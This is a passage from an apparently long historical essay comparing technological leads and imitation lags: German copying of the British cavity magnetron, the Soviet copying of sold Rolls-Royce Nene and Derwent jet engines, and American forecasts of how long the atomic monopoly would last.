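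Britain therefore led because it had a sealed valve that manufacturers could produce in quantity and armed forces already waiting for it, not because it knew a principle that others did not. According to Redhead, two British firms had made 2,000 magnetrons by the end of 1941.

### The Tizard mission

Britain shared this lead with the United States within seven months. In early 1940 Sir Henry Tizard, the scientist who had chaired the committee behind British radar, proposed a mission to give the Americans and Canadians Britain's military secrets in return for help with technology and production. Some officials feared that German intelligence would learn about the magnetron through leaks in America. France fell in June, and Churchill finally approved the mission on 9 August.

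Edward Bowen, the mission's radar expert, packed the twelfth of GEC's new magnetrons into a black metal box with blueprints and manuals, and the box crossed the Atlantic by liner. He and his colleagues showed the magnetron to American scientists on 19 September 1940. Bell Laboratories tested it in early October and got ten times the power of the best American valves at five times the frequency. Alfred Loomis, the financier and amateur physicist who chaired the American microwave committee, thought the magnetron would save his country two years.

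Loomis and his colleagues set up the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to exploit the device. On 4 January 1941, three and a half months after the Americans first saw the magnetron, the laboratory's staff had a rough ten-centimetre radar working on a roof. Brittain says that the laboratory's magnetrons went into more than 100 radar systems during the war. The Americans had much help that an enemy would not have had. Bowen stayed on as an adviser, and British researchers passed on improvements as they made them. The most important was *strapping*, first tried in September 1941, which connected alternate segments of the copper block. It stopped the valve from jumping between frequencies and in one comparison raised its efficiency from 12% to 55%.

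### The dispute over flying it above Germany

The Royal Navy tried a production ten-centimetre radar at sea in March 1941. A set lost at sea would usually sink, but one lost over Germany would probably come down on land. This led to an argument about using H2S there, a radar that drew a rough map of the ground so that bombers could find towns through cloud and darkness. The core of its magnetron was a solid block of copper that would probably survive a crash, and anyone who found it could measure the holes in it.

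At the end of 1941 the authorities approved a version of H2S that used a klystron instead of the magnetron. Ciardiello (2019), in *Cavity magnetron*, regards this as a political choice rather than a technical one, since the Germans would have learned from a captured klystron only what Britain could do at the start of 1940. The electronics firm EMI got a contract for 50 sets. Then a Halifax bomber carrying the magnetron version crashed during comparison tests, killing the EMI design team, including its leader, the television pioneer Alan Blumlein. On 15 July 1942 the government cancelled the klystron contract and allowed aircraft to carry the magnetron over the Continent.

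Bernard Lovell, who led the development of H2S, later thought the caution had been a mistake. In a 2007 interview, he estimated that secrecy had delayed his equipment by six months. He thought the delay mattered little to Bomber Command, which had other navigation aids, but a great deal to Coastal Command, which hunted submarines with a similar radar. He estimated that it had led to the loss of nearly a million tons of merchant shipping, though he admitted that this was "just calculation". The figure assumes that the sets would have been ready six months earlier and that the Germans would have been as slow to notice the new wavelength as they were in 1943.

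### The Rotterdam set

British bombers first used H2S over Germany on the night of 30 January 1943, against Hamburg. Three nights later, on 2/3 February, the Germans shot down a Stirling bomber near Rotterdam and found the set in the wreckage, so the magnetron stayed secret for less than a week after the first raid.

Historians disagree about how much the captured magnetron surprised the Germans. Redhead writes that they were astonished and had done no work on cavity magnetrons before the war. But Telefunken had held a patent on one since the 1930s, and Otto Hachenberg, the young engineer the firm sent to collect the pieces, told Lovell decades later that he had not been particularly surprised. In a filmed interview for Web of Stories, Lovell recalls receiving a secret report that Hachenberg wrote in 1943, which described the valve as a copy of a Russian patent. This wartime report makes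 Hachenberg's memory more credible. Telefunken's specialists probably knew the principle but had not seen a light, powerful valve already in enemy use.

The German response is unusually well documented because the committee that ran it left 525 pages of minutes, which Bauer (2009) goes through meeting by meeting in *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology*. The committee, named after Rotterdam, first met in Berlin on 22 February 1943, 19 days after the find, under Leo Brandt of Telefunken. It decided to build a warning receiver, copy the British set part for part, and later design a German version.

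The receiver, called Naxos, was the easiest of these. It had a small rotating antenna, a crystal detector and an amplifier, and it showed the direction of a transmitting centimetric radar. It had a range advantage over radar because it received the signal directly, and the strength of a direct signal falls with the square of the distance, while an echo's falls with the fourth power. In a trial in autumn 1943, a Naxos on Telefunken's test tower picked up bombers 180 to 200 km away.

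By 19 May 1943 the German navy had five Naxos sets working, though Bauer suspects they were only on trial. The version for night fighters took much longer. In April 1944 the committee heard that 30 were ready but the forces had none yet. The British eventually had to change how they used H2S because of the receivers. On 22 July 1944 Bomber Command's signals staff recommended that crews keep H2S switched off until they were within 40 miles of enemy territory.

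Telefunken copied the magnetron quickly. At the committee's second meeting, on 17 March 1943, its valve expert Karl Steimel compared a German sample with a British one, so Bauer infers that he had built a complete copy within six weeks of the crash. The German valve, the LMS10, included the strapping that British researchers had taken 19 months to add to their first design. By 22 June a complete radar, still using many of the original British parts, was working on top of an anti-aircraft tower in Berlin and had flown in trials. That took about four and a half months, only a month longer than the Radiation Laboratory had needed to get a set working on its roof with Bowen's help.

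The German engineers then redesigned the radar as the Berlin A, which was about half the size of H2S and 60% lighter. But they had delivered only about 35 by the start of July 1944, most or all of them for trials. Bauer estimates that Germany built about 500 Berlin sets in all, and that perhaps 100 were in use when the war ended. A night-fighter version shot down several aircraft in the last days of the war.

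The table uses Redhead's date for the invention and Bauer's dates for the German milestones. Most of the end dates are dates of meetings, so the events may have happened a little earlier.

| Clock | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention to disclosure in America | 21 February 1940 | 19 September 1940 | 7 months |
| Invention to capture | 21 February 1940 | 3 February 1943 | 2 years, 11 months |
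| Capture to copy of the valve | 3 February 1943 | 17 March 1943 | 6 weeks |
| Capture to first warning receivers | 3 February 1943 | 19 May 1943 | 3½ months |
| Capture to working copy of the radar | 3 February 1943 | 22 June 1943 | 4½ months |
| Capture to 35 German-designed sets | 3 February 1943 | 1 July 1944 | 17 months |
| Capture to night-fighter radar in combat | 3 February 1943 | spring 1945 | about 2 years, 2 months |

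The imitation lag was therefore at least 17 months, and longer if the trial sets do not count as service. The British lead was longer than this lag, because it also includes the years before the Germans had a sample. About three years and four months passed between the first production set at sea in March 1941 and the 35 Berlin sets. Blanchard and colleagues put the Allied advantage over German radar at two or three years.

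### Why the German sets came late

The lack of a sample can explain the German delay only up to February 1943. After that, German engineers had a complete design, and within weeks a second set, but they still could not produce the valves in quantity. In July 1943 the Sanitas works, which normally made X-ray equipment, was turning out ten LMS10s a week. Bombs destroyed that part of the factory around the beginning of September. Telefunken took over, but it made no more than five a month and had not increased that rate by December. Bauer thinks Germany may have made up to 1,000 of these valves during the war. The Imperial War Museums put the combined output of Britain, the United States and Canada at well over a million magnetrons of all kinds.

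Bauer blames the delay on wartime bombing, overstretched factories and too few engineers. Making a single test valve could stop a production line for a day. Field Marshal Milch, who oversaw aircraft production, ordered the transfer of 150 engineers to industry only in March 1944. They were to work on radar at the next shorter wavelength, three centimetres. Germany also had too little cobalt for strong permanent magnets, so the Berlin sets used heavier electromagnets that needed their own current.

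But his own evidence shows that the trouble began before the bombs fell on Sanitas. In June 1943 two manufacturers together delivered five valves a week. The first copied radar had a range of 6 km in July, when the committee thought it should reach at least 20 km. In October one copy reached 60 to 70 km, far better than the others, and Bauer can only guess at the reasons. Steimel did not conclude until February 1944 that British transmitters were more powerful because they fed a higher voltage to the magnetron. The engineers also had to work out for themselves how to make the other parts a radar needed, including crystal detectors, a valve that shielded the receiver from the transmitter's pulse, and screens whose picture lasted long enough to read.

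Ciardiello writes that German industry had also given up research on shorter wavelengths from 1936, concentrating on those between about half a metre and three metres. According to the Centre for German Communication and related Technology's *Some Aspects of German Airborne Radar Technology, 1942 to 1945* (2006), German engineers thought these wavelengths good enough, while Göring and many pilots despised radar in aircraft as unfit for man-to-man combat. C. Lorenz, one of the two big electronics firms, got little advanced radar work until 1942 or 1943 because it had an American owner. Hachenberg told Lovell that Hitler had ordered the engineers to ignore the magnetron and continue with what they had. This claim is second-hand, but such an order would not have been unusual. Lovell recalls that in 1940 the head of his own laboratory was told to move everyone to existing equipment, and that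 a deputy persuaded him to leave a small group on centimetric radar.

The Allies had meanwhile moved on to a three-centimetre wavelength, which gave a sharper picture. The Germans captured an American set of this type around the turn of 1944. Telefunken had samples of its own three-centimetre valve by about August, but by Ciardiello's count it went into only a few tens of sets. German engineers had good reason to persist, since their trials suggested that jamming a centimetric radar with chaff took perhaps 25 times as much foil. A 1945 Bomber Command report judged that German centimetric radar would have been extremely hard to counter, and that the Germans might have made great progress with it in another twelve months.

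That judgement matters to the argument between Lovell and the advocates of secrecy. The committee expected the first 50 night-fighter sets in July 1944. If Britain had lost its first H2S set six months earlier, and everything that followed had also happened six months earlier, the sets would have been due in January 1944, when Germany could still send up 200 to 400 night fighters against a raid. By autumn 1944 it could manage only 40 to 80. Secrecy may therefore have saved some bomber crews. But the night-fighter sets did not reach combat until spring 1945. Had they arrived six months earlier, Germany would already have been too short of fuel and fighters for them to make much difference.

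## Jet engines and the sale of the Nene to the Soviet Union

Britain and Germany invented the turbojet independently and at almost the same time, so neither had a monopoly on it. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, applied for a patent in January 1930. The Air Ministry had no interest in the idea and saw no reason to keep the patent secret. A few years later Hans von Ohain, a physicist at Göttingen, began work on a similar engine, and in 1936 he took it to the aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel. Both men had an engine running on a test bench in 1937.

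Heinkel wanted to be the first to fly a jet and could pay for it himself. Whittle depended on a small company, Power Jets, which had few staff and little government funding before the war. Germany therefore flew a jet well before Britain, but the gap closed later.

| Milestone | Germany | Britain | German lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First engine on the test bench | 1937 | 12 April 1937 | roughly none |
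| First flight of a jet aircraft | 27 August 1939 | 15 May 1941 | 20½ months |
| First flight on jet power of the fighter that later saw combat | 18 July 1942 | 5 March 1943 | 7½ months |
| First combat | late July 1944 | late July 1944 | a few days at most |

Trouble with engines delayed the fighters in both countries. The German fighter, the Messerschmitt Me 262, used the Junkers Jumo 004 rather than von Ohain's design. The Jumo had an *axial* compressor, which pushes air straight back through rows of small blades. Whittle's engines had a *centrifugal* compressor, a spinning disc that flings air outwards. The centrifugal type is simpler and sturdier, but it makes the engine wider, and the axial type can deliver more power and better fuel economy. A Jumo 004 often lasted 25 hours or less. MAPS Air Museum's *Kilmov VK 1F* (2024) attributes the poor durability of the German engines to a wartime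 shortage of rare metals.

Part of the trouble in Britain was strained relations between Whittle and the Ministry of Aircraft Production, which nearly ended the project (Nahum, 2002, *World War to Cold War*, a thesis on the British aircraft industry). Rolls-Royce took over production and built a version of Whittle's W.2 engine in small numbers from late 1943, according to Ingenium's *Hold on to your shovel, it’s time to clear the snow!*, an article from Canada's national science museums. The first squadron of Gloster Meteors went into action with it in July 1944. By then Germany could build jets faster, and it finished about 1,400 Me 262s before the war ended.

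### The handover to the United States

The United States had no turbojet in April 1941, when General Henry Arnold, the head of its army's air arm, visited Britain and learned of Whittle's. He asked for the engine, and the British government agreed. On 1 October 1941 a bomber flew one to America, along with drawings of a more powerful model and a few men from Power Jets. Arnold's staff gave the work to General Electric, which already made turbines that ran in hot exhaust gas to boost piston engines.

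General Electric ran its own version of the British engine on 18 April 1942, six and a half months after the original left Britain. The Bell Airacomet flew with two of them on 1 October 1942, 16½ months after the first British jet flight, but it was no faster than good piston fighters and never saw combat. The first useful American jet fighter, the Lockheed P-80, made its first flight in January 1944 with a British engine. The gift of the British engine let the Americans fly a jet within a year, but they did not have a jet fighter ready for service until 1945.

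### Why Britain sold the engines

The Rolls-Royce Nene, a centrifugal engine, was the most powerful British turbojet by the end of the war. Grace's Guide's *Rolls-Royce Engines* says the company designed and built it in five months and first ran it on 27 October 1944. It gave 5,000 pounds of thrust, about two and a half times as much as the Jumo 004. British aircraft makers used it little because Rolls-Royce was soon offering the Avon, an axial engine.

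The Soviet Union badly needed an engine of that size. Its first jet fighters, which flew in April 1946, used copies of the Jumo 004 and of a BMW engine with even less thrust. They could stay up only briefly, and the first Soviet-designed jet engine, the Lyulka TR-1, was a failure (Placha Hetman, 2020, *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45*). According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, Moscow ordered 20 Nenes and Derwents in the spring of 1946 without inquiring first. (The Derwent was a smaller Rolls-Royce engine.) The order came with a warning that a refusal could hurt relations and end any hope of buying Soviet timber. The Soviet government also asked for the right to manufacture the engines.

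British ministers refused to grant manufacturing rights. They also withheld the export licence for some months on security grounds, but granted it in the autumn. George Strauss, the Minister of Supply, told Parliament that Rolls-Royce got permission to sell ten Nenes in September 1946 and 15 more in March 1947 (Hansard, 1948). He later put the total at 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents, 55 engines in all (Hansard, 1951). Delivery finished by January 1948.

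Other sources give different totals. Placha Hetman lists shipments of 30 Derwents but only 15 Nenes, though he notes that other data give 25 Nenes. The second licence was for 15, so he probably missed the first ten. A 1953 report on FlightGlobal gives 35 Nenes, which seems to be a misprint because the speech it summarises gave 25. Strauss told the Commons that a commercial contract fixed the price, so the RAF Museum's *Mikoyan-Gurevich MiG-15bis* wrongly describes the engine as a gift.

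The official reason for the licence, given by the junior minister John Freeman in Hansard (1948), was that the Nene had come off the secret list in the normal way, so a refusal would have gone against export policy at the time. This explains little, because engines off the secret list were still subject to export control, as the Minister of Defence confirmed in Hansard (1949), and the government had already used that control to delay this order.

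Britain also sold the engines because it had large debts and wanted Soviet timber and better relations with Moscow. Clement Attlee's government had offered to sell any RAF aircraft to any country with the cash. The Air Ministry was not worried about the sale, and it passed on Rolls-Royce's assurance that the firm could stay several steps ahead of any customer. But the Foreign Secretary, Ernest Bevin, warned Attlee that the Soviets might be making copies in as little as three to five years, and at one meeting he burst out "How mad we are!" Stalin is supposed to have asked what fool would sell his secrets, though The National Interest's *How a British Turbojet Allowed Russia's MiG-15 to Fight the Air Force* reports the remark only as a story.

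The archives do not support Labour politicians' later claim that nobody in 1946 could have foreseen the Cold War. *A Completely Open Race* (Hall 2019), a study of British and Soviet rivalry over German scientists, shows that many British planners already expected the Soviet Union to be the enemy in any future war. They also assumed that its technical backwardness would cancel out its larger forces. In May 1946 the Joint Intelligence Committee feared that the combination of German expertise and Soviet resources might prove the most important result of the occupation of Germany. Ministers approved the sale a few months later, against the advice of the Foreign Secretary.

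### Why Britain kept the manufacturing rights

In July 1946 the British government classed the manufacturing rights to all jet engines as secret. A buyer of these rights gets the drawings, tolerances and alloy treatments, and usually help from the maker's engineers, as well as the engine. The British therefore thought they could sell engines without giving away how to make them. The same distinction between selling a product and sharing how to make it comes up in current debates over AI chip exports.

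The Joint Intelligence Committee also tried to keep Russian engineers out of Rolls-Royce's factories. It refused to allow visits, although an agreement with the Soviets already contained a clause about them. Its members thought that the concession would win little goodwill and that Britain had something to lose.

In December 1946 a Soviet mission toured seven British firms, including Rolls-Royce, according to Placha Hetman. The mission included the aircraft designer Artem Mikoyan, the engine designer Vladimir Klimov, who stayed until February, and a metallurgist. MAPS Air Museum repeats an unsourced story that Soviet visitors to Rolls-Royce carried off metal shavings on their shoes. Even if the story is true, it hardly matters, because the Soviet Union soon owned 55 complete engines and, as Hansard shows, the normal set of spare parts.

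It is less clear whether the Soviets also got drawings. The Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-500* says that technical documents came with the engines, but Placha Hetman says that intelligence agents obtained the documents. The museum may mean only handbooks for running and servicing an engine, which a buyer would expect to receive.

### Copying the Derwent and the Nene

The Soviet government decided to copy the British engines before it received any. In January 1947, Mikoyan's mission reported that British engines were well ahead of German ones and highlighted Nimonic 80, the alloy in the British turbine blades. On 15 February, the government secretly ordered industry to copy both the Nene and the Derwent. The first ten Derwents left for Murmansk on 21 March.

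Soviet factories could not make Nimonic 80, so they used their own alloy, KhN80T. It crept much faster, which damaged the turbine. The castings were also hard to make, and inspectors rejected more than 30% of them. Soviet engineers caused some of the other faults by simplifying the Derwent's fuel system, which made the fuel burn unevenly, and by replacing the engine's ten combustion chambers with nine slightly larger ones, which cracked.

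The RD-500, the Soviet copy of the Derwent, first ran on 31 December 1947 and passed a 100-hour official test in September 1948, but in service it seldom lasted that long. According to Placha Hetman, it produced 11% less thrust than the original and burned about a third more fuel per unit of thrust. Early engines each took 20,000 hours of labour to build, but by March 1949 this had fallen to 4,700. The two factories built about 760 engines that year, up from 97 in 1948.

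Less detail survives about the Nene copy, the RD-45, although it had the same problems at first. Klimov then enlarged the combustion chambers and the turbine to let in more air. The resulting VK-1 gave 6,000 pounds of thrust, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Russian VK-1 Jet*, a fifth more than the Nene. Museo del Aire y del Espacio's *Klimov VK-1* (2024) says that the Soviet government authorised production in December 1948 with only 25 hours between overhauls, against 125 for the British Derwent. The museum treats the VK-1 as the RD-45 under a new name, so the 25 hours may refer to the earlier engine.

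The MiG-15 fighter first flew on 30 December 1947. Placha Hetman says it had a Soviet RD-45, which is doubtful because the simpler Derwent copy did not run until the next day. It probably flew with one of the engines supplied by Rolls-Royce. The British government's 1953 account also describes a prototype with the Nene itself in July 1948. According to the same account, the copied engine was being produced in quantity and the MiG-15 was in squadrons by October 1949. The RAF Museum dates the aircraft's service to 1948, which is hard to reconcile with the engine entering production that December.

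The table measures from the first shipment to Murmansk. The British government dated the start of the sale to December 1946, and using that date would add about three months to each interval that begins with the shipment.

| Clock | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shipment to first flight of the MiG-15 | 21 March 1947 | 30 December 1947 | 9 months |
| First shipment to first run of the Derwent copy | 21 March 1947 | 31 December 1947 | 9 months |
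| First shipment to 100-hour test of the Derwent copy | 21 March 1947 | September 1948 | 18 months |
| First shipment to copied Nenes in squadrons | 21 March 1947 | by October 1949 | at most 2 years, 7 months |
| First run of the Nene to copied Nenes in squadrons | 27 October 1944 | by October 1949 | at most 5 years |

The imitation lag was therefore at most a little over two and a half years, about half the time Soviet industry had needed to get its copy of the B-29 into service in large numbers. It was also shorter than the low end of Bevin's forecast.

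The American company Pratt & Whitney copied the Nene at the same time, with Britain's full help. It took out a licence in 1947 and made the engine as the J42, mainly for the Grumman Panther, a naval fighter. The Panther joined its first squadron in 1949, when the Soviet copies were certainly in squadrons too. The Americans were in less of a hurry, and they got a more durable engine. Still, if a licensed maker with the drawings needed about two years, the refusal of manufacturing rights cannot have delayed the Soviet Union much, though it seems to have lowered the quality of the Soviet engines.

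Rolls-Royce never received any money for the copies. Placha Hetman says that Whitney Straight, a director of the firm, discovered them in Beijing in 1958 while inspecting a MiG-15. The firm then claimed some £200 million. The copying was already public by then, because a minister had told the Commons in November 1951 that captured MiG engines were copies of the Nene (Hansard, 1951). The Soviet Union, meanwhile, charged Poland for a licence to build the engine.

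### The MiG-15 in Korea

The MiG-15s that appeared over Korea in November 1950 could outfly every American aircraft then in the war. They were about 100 mph faster in level flight than the F-80C, America's main jet there, and they shot down or damaged B-29 bombers almost whenever they broke through the escort. Only the F-86 Sabre was a match for them. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the US Air Force, told a secret Senate hearing in 1951 that the Soviet version of the Nene was better than any American jet engine. He may have been right about thrust, and a fighter that flies short missions near its base can tolerate an engine that needs frequent overhauls.

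The MiG's performance also depended on its swept wings, which delay the sharp rise in drag near the speed of sound. Their design owed a good deal to German wartime research. Britain had the Nene years earlier, but in 1950 its fighter squadrons still flew straight-winged Meteors and Vampires. Britain's lead in engines did not give the RAF better fighters than its rivals, because nobody in Britain had combined the best engine with the best airframe.

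### The Commons debate of 1953

MPs argued most fully about the sale in a half-hour debate after midnight on 23 June 1953. A Conservative councillor from Dudley had told a party meeting that any change to a British jet engine appeared on Russian engines within a month, though he admitted that this was hearsay. George Wigg, the Labour MP for Dudley, asked the Conservative government whether it was true. Duncan Sandys, the Minister of Supply, said it was not, then used the question to attack Labour, saying that the sale had cut Britain's technical lead by about two years (Hansard, 1953).

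Wigg called the debate to answer him, and Hansard (1953) records the whole exchange. Wigg argued that the Nene was on the open list, so any air attaché in London could learn its outward details. He said the real secret was know-how, which a buyer could not get by owning the engine, and that the engineers of high reputation he had asked all agreed. He also suggested that without the Nene the Soviets might have continued with the Messerschmitt prototypes they had captured, with results that nobody could know. He accused the Conservatives of following the same policy, because they had just put two newer Derwents on the open list.

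A. R. W. Low, Sandys's deputy, replied that Britain's lead over the Soviet Union in jet engines had shrunk from about five years in 1946 to "three years or less in this type of engine" by 1949, though Britain had developed other types in the meantime. Later writers repeat this estimate. Low said that an engine on the open list still could not leave the country without a licence, and that its drawings and manufacturing data stayed secret. He thought that selling the engines had been madness, but that selling the rights would have been a greater folly.

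Wigg and his engineers were right that know-how mattered. The Soviets lacked the British skill with alloys and had trouble with turbine blades, but this only lowered the quality of their engines. They still had thousands of usable fighters because they accepted a short engine life and built replacements. Know-how has kept later, hotter jet engines from being copied for much longer, in some cases for decades. According to a Labour member in the 1951 exchange, experts at the Ministry of Supply made the stronger claim that the Russians could learn nothing from the engines, which the captured MiGs disprove.

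The suggestion that the Nene drew the Soviets away from better German designs is weak. Low said he could find no evidence for it, and asked why they would use the Nene if it was not superior to their other engines. The dates also support him. On 2 April 1946, before any British engine arrived, a meeting under Stalin rejected a plan to copy the Me 262, according to Weapons and Warfare, an anonymous history site and not a strong source. Work on German engines continued after the sale. Soviet troops deported 2,552 German specialists on 22 October 1946, some of them from Junkers and BMW. A CIA report (1955) describes tests of a large BMW engine at Kuybyshev that ended when hot gas eroded the blades.

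Soviet development of axial engines does not seem to have been held back. In 1952 the Soviet Union still had none that could carry a bomber to the United States and back, and American officials tried to stop Britain from exporting the Comet airliner with Avon engines. The dispute lasted nearly two years (Engel 2000, *We are not concerned who the buyer is*). The British offered safeguards, including allowing only British technicians to do scheduled maintenance for the first 18 months. Then several Comets broke up in flight, which ended the export plans. On May Day 1954 new Soviet bombers flew over Moscow with axial engines that looked far more powerful than the Avon.

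Low's two-year figure is usually treated with too little caution. He did not explain how he arrived at either the five years or the three. The difference between them measures the effect of the sale only if the lead would otherwise have stayed at five years, and it might have shrunk anyway as the German specialists settled in. Low was also a minister with a party interest in making the figure large.

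The dates suggest that the sale saved the Soviet Union about four years at most, and two is a reasonable guess. If the five-year lead meant that Soviet designers would have matched the Nene on their own in 1951, the copies of October 1949 came about two years early. Engines as powerful as those in the bombers of 1954 must have taken longer to develop than one like the Nene, so the Soviets would probably have equalled the Nene some time before 1954 without British help. The saving would be smaller if they could have obtained a Nene elsewhere, which they might have done, since Britain sold the engine to other countries and British officials thought some Western air forces insecure.

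If the MiG-15 had arrived in Korea in November 1952 instead of November 1950, it would have fought in only the last eight or nine months of the war.

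## How long American officials and scientists expected the atomic monopoly to last

Between the summer of 1945 and the Soviet test of August 1949, Americans variously predicted that the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb in two years, in twenty years, or never. Most expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. In the week of the test, the government still estimated that a Soviet bomb was almost four years away.

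The forecasts are good evidence of how the leading country judged its own lead, but not of how long leads last. They also affected what officials did. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, argues that officials were slow to rebuild their intelligence service after the war because they thought they had years to spare. The weak service then produced poor estimates, which gave officials no reason to hurry.

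### The forecasts

Groves, who knew more about the American project than anyone else, gave three estimates in three months. On 28 September 1945 he told the War Department that the Soviet Union would need three years to learn the science and five years of major effort to solve the industrial problems, or seven to ten years at a peacetime pace. Gordin treats this as a ten-year estimate, but Groves's figures allow for a bomb in five years if the Soviets worked on the science and the industrial problems at the same time. That would have been about a year after their actual first test in August 1949. On 9 October he told a House committee that another great power would need five to 20 years, depending on how "all-out" its effort was. On 29 November he told a Senate committee that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy, and that 20 was more likely.

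Groves had taken advice from the companies that built his plants. On 1 June 1945 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked their executives how long the Soviets would need to copy their work. Walter Carpenter of DuPont, which had completed the Hanford plutonium works in 27 months, estimated that the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a similar plant, even with the basic plans. The Soviets started up their plutonium reactor three years after the meeting and their extraction plant six months later.

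James Rafferty of Union Carbide, which ran the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build such a plant without American knowledge and at least three years with it. His forecast was better than Carpenter's, since the Soviets had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, even with Fuchs's reports.

The Manhattan Project built several kinds of plant at once, but a rival needed only one source of fissile material. Groves seems to have counted all the plants when he estimated how long the Soviets would take. In June 1948 he wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that they would have needed at least a decade even if they had received every American blueprint on the day Japan surrendered. The drawings for Oak Ridge alone, he wrote, would weigh more than 230 tons. But Oak Ridge enriched uranium, and the Soviet bomb of the following year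 used plutonium. Groves also joked that the Soviets would waste a couple of years searching the plans for a trick. Stalin and Beria had in fact distrusted the first reports from their spies.

Physicists mostly gave shorter forecasts. Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade the American government to start its bomb project, told Congress in October 1945 that the Soviets might need six years to build a bomb. In a 1946 article, Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated that several countries could build one in five years, after comparing their motives, scientists, industry, starting points and access to uranium.

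Houghton found scientists who expected an even shorter monopoly. In June 1945 a group under James Franck, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, estimated that the Soviets would need three or four years at most to build a bomb. The chemist Irving Langmuir told the Senate in November that they would need three. Harrison Brown, who had worked on plutonium, warned early in 1946 that the United States might lose its monopoly in another three years. All of these forecasts were slightly too short, so they are exceptions to Gordin's remark that even the lower guesses were too long.

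By 1948 some well-informed scientists had become less worried that the Soviets would soon have a bomb. Arthur Compton, who had directed the Chicago laboratory, told a reporter that the Soviets were at least four years from a bomb and that he would not be surprised if they had none before 1970. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, wrote in a letter that April that they would not have one "for a long time to come". When the letter was read at his security hearing in 1954, he called it "a bad guess".

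In the table, "too late" means the forecaster expected the Soviet test later than it came. Where a forecaster gave a number of years, the error is calculated by counting those years from the date of the forecast. William Laurence was a journalist who had reported on the Manhattan Project from the inside.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1945 | Franck's group | 3 to 4 years at most | 2 to 14 months too early |
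| 28 September 1945 | Groves | 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace | 3 to 6 years too late |
| 9 October 1945 | Groves | 5 to 20 years | 1 to 16 years too late |
| 18 October 1945 | Szilard | 6 years | 2 years too late |
| November 1945 | Langmuir | 3 years | 9 months too early |
| 29 November 1945 | Groves | 15 to 20 years | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Early 1946 | Brown | 3 years | about 6 months too early |
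| 1946 | Bethe and Seitz | 5 years | about 2 years too late |
| October 1946 | The CIA's predecessor | 1950 to 1953 | 4 months to 4 years too late |
| April 1948 | Oppenheimer | "a long time to come" | the test came 16 months later |
| May 1948 | Compton | at least 4 years, perhaps not before 1970 | almost 3 to over 20 years too late |
| July 1948 | CIA | mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most probable | 10 months and almost 4 years too late |
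| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 | 16 months too late |
| November 1948 | Laurence | about 4 years | 3 years too late |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | unchanged since July 1948 | unchanged |

The later forecasts were worse than their errors in years suggest, because they were made closer to the first Soviet test. Szilard expected the monopoly to last six more years when a little under four remained. Laurence expected it to last four more years when the test was less than ten months away, which was proportionally about as far off as Groves's forecast of 20 years.

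### Why people with more secrets guessed longer

Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to predict a longer monopoly, and that the shorter predictions were more accurate.

He explains the first mostly by secrecy, which divided the evidence. Few outsiders knew of the uranium Trust that made Groves so confident. Intelligence agencies could not legally pool everything they had, and they did not trust one another. The United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union. In 1949 the CIA began to train former Soviet citizens and drop them in by air, but the Soviet police arrested and shot almost all of them. Hardly any forecaster could allow for the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, because their existence was secret. Groves knew the most about them but apparently did not allow for them either.

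The Air Force, which would deliver the bombs, also had an interest in forecasts of a short monopoly, while the Navy, which may have feared becoming obsolete, preferred forecasts of a long one. The Air Force's intelligence staff nevertheless agreed to the CIA's July 1948 estimate, which gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) is therefore too generous in crediting the Air Force as the one institution that got the date right.

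Access to secrets does not fully separate the two groups, however. Bethe had run the theoretical work at Los Alamos, and in September 1945, 300 of the laboratory's scientists signed a memorandum warning that another country could probably have a bomb "within a few years". They disagreed with Groves about the main obstacle. Physicists thought it was the physics, which they knew was manageable, partly because many of them had worked with Soviet physicists before the war, while engineers thought it was industry and considered Soviet industry hopeless.

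Scientists and officials also differed in politics. Many of the scientists wanted international control of atomic energy, and a short monopoly was a strong argument for it. Houghton thinks they lost their influence with officials because of this campaign, and that officials listened to people with a low opinion of Soviet science. He writes that President Truman was convinced the Soviets would never build a bomb. Some American scientists also thought that a dictatorship would ruin its own research. Stalin's government had purged Soviet genetics, and in December 1948 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* warned that the same attacks had reached atomic physics.

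### What the forecasters left out

Groves was largely right that uranium and industry would delay the Soviet bomb more than the physics would. Gordin says that Groves and everyone else failed to account for Stalin, who could force a poor country to put the bomb ahead of its people's needs and strip factories from Eastern Europe to supply the project.

Some of them had considered the possibility of an all-out Soviet effort and dismissed it. Groves told Congress that the date of the first Soviet bomb depended on how hard the Soviets tried. In November 1947 Hanson Baldwin, the military editor of the *New York Times*, reported that officials in Washington thought the Soviet Union could not concentrate enough people and machinery on the bomb unless it was to "neglect dangerously other major developments". The Soviet Union was doing roughly that. Three days before Baldwin's article appeared, Vyacheslav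 Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, had declared that the secret of the bomb had long ceased to exist. Few Americans had reason to believe him, because he would have wanted to deter an attack whether or not the claim was true. In fact the Soviet Union could not yet make a bomb, since it had no plutonium reactor until 1948.

Gordin argues that the physicists' predictions were closer than Groves's because terror could speed up everything except the physics, so the time the physics took determined the date. The Soviet record does not fit this well, since in 1949 the test had to wait for plutonium, an industrial product. It seems more likely that the physicists underestimated the industrial work, Groves underestimated how much Stalin would spend on it, and the physicists' error happened to be smaller.

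These forecasts cannot show that outsiders predict better than insiders, because they all concern a single event. When an event comes early, every short forecast looks good. If Stalin had waited a few years before giving the bomb priority, Groves's first estimate would now look sound. Historians also tend to quote forecasts that are striking or came from famous people, so the quoted forecasts are a poor sample of what Americans thought.

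### The meaning of "five years"

Gordin argues that forecasters could agree on "five years" for contradictory reasons because they rarely said which milestone they had in mind. The agreement reassured them, as if several independent arguments had led to the same estimate.

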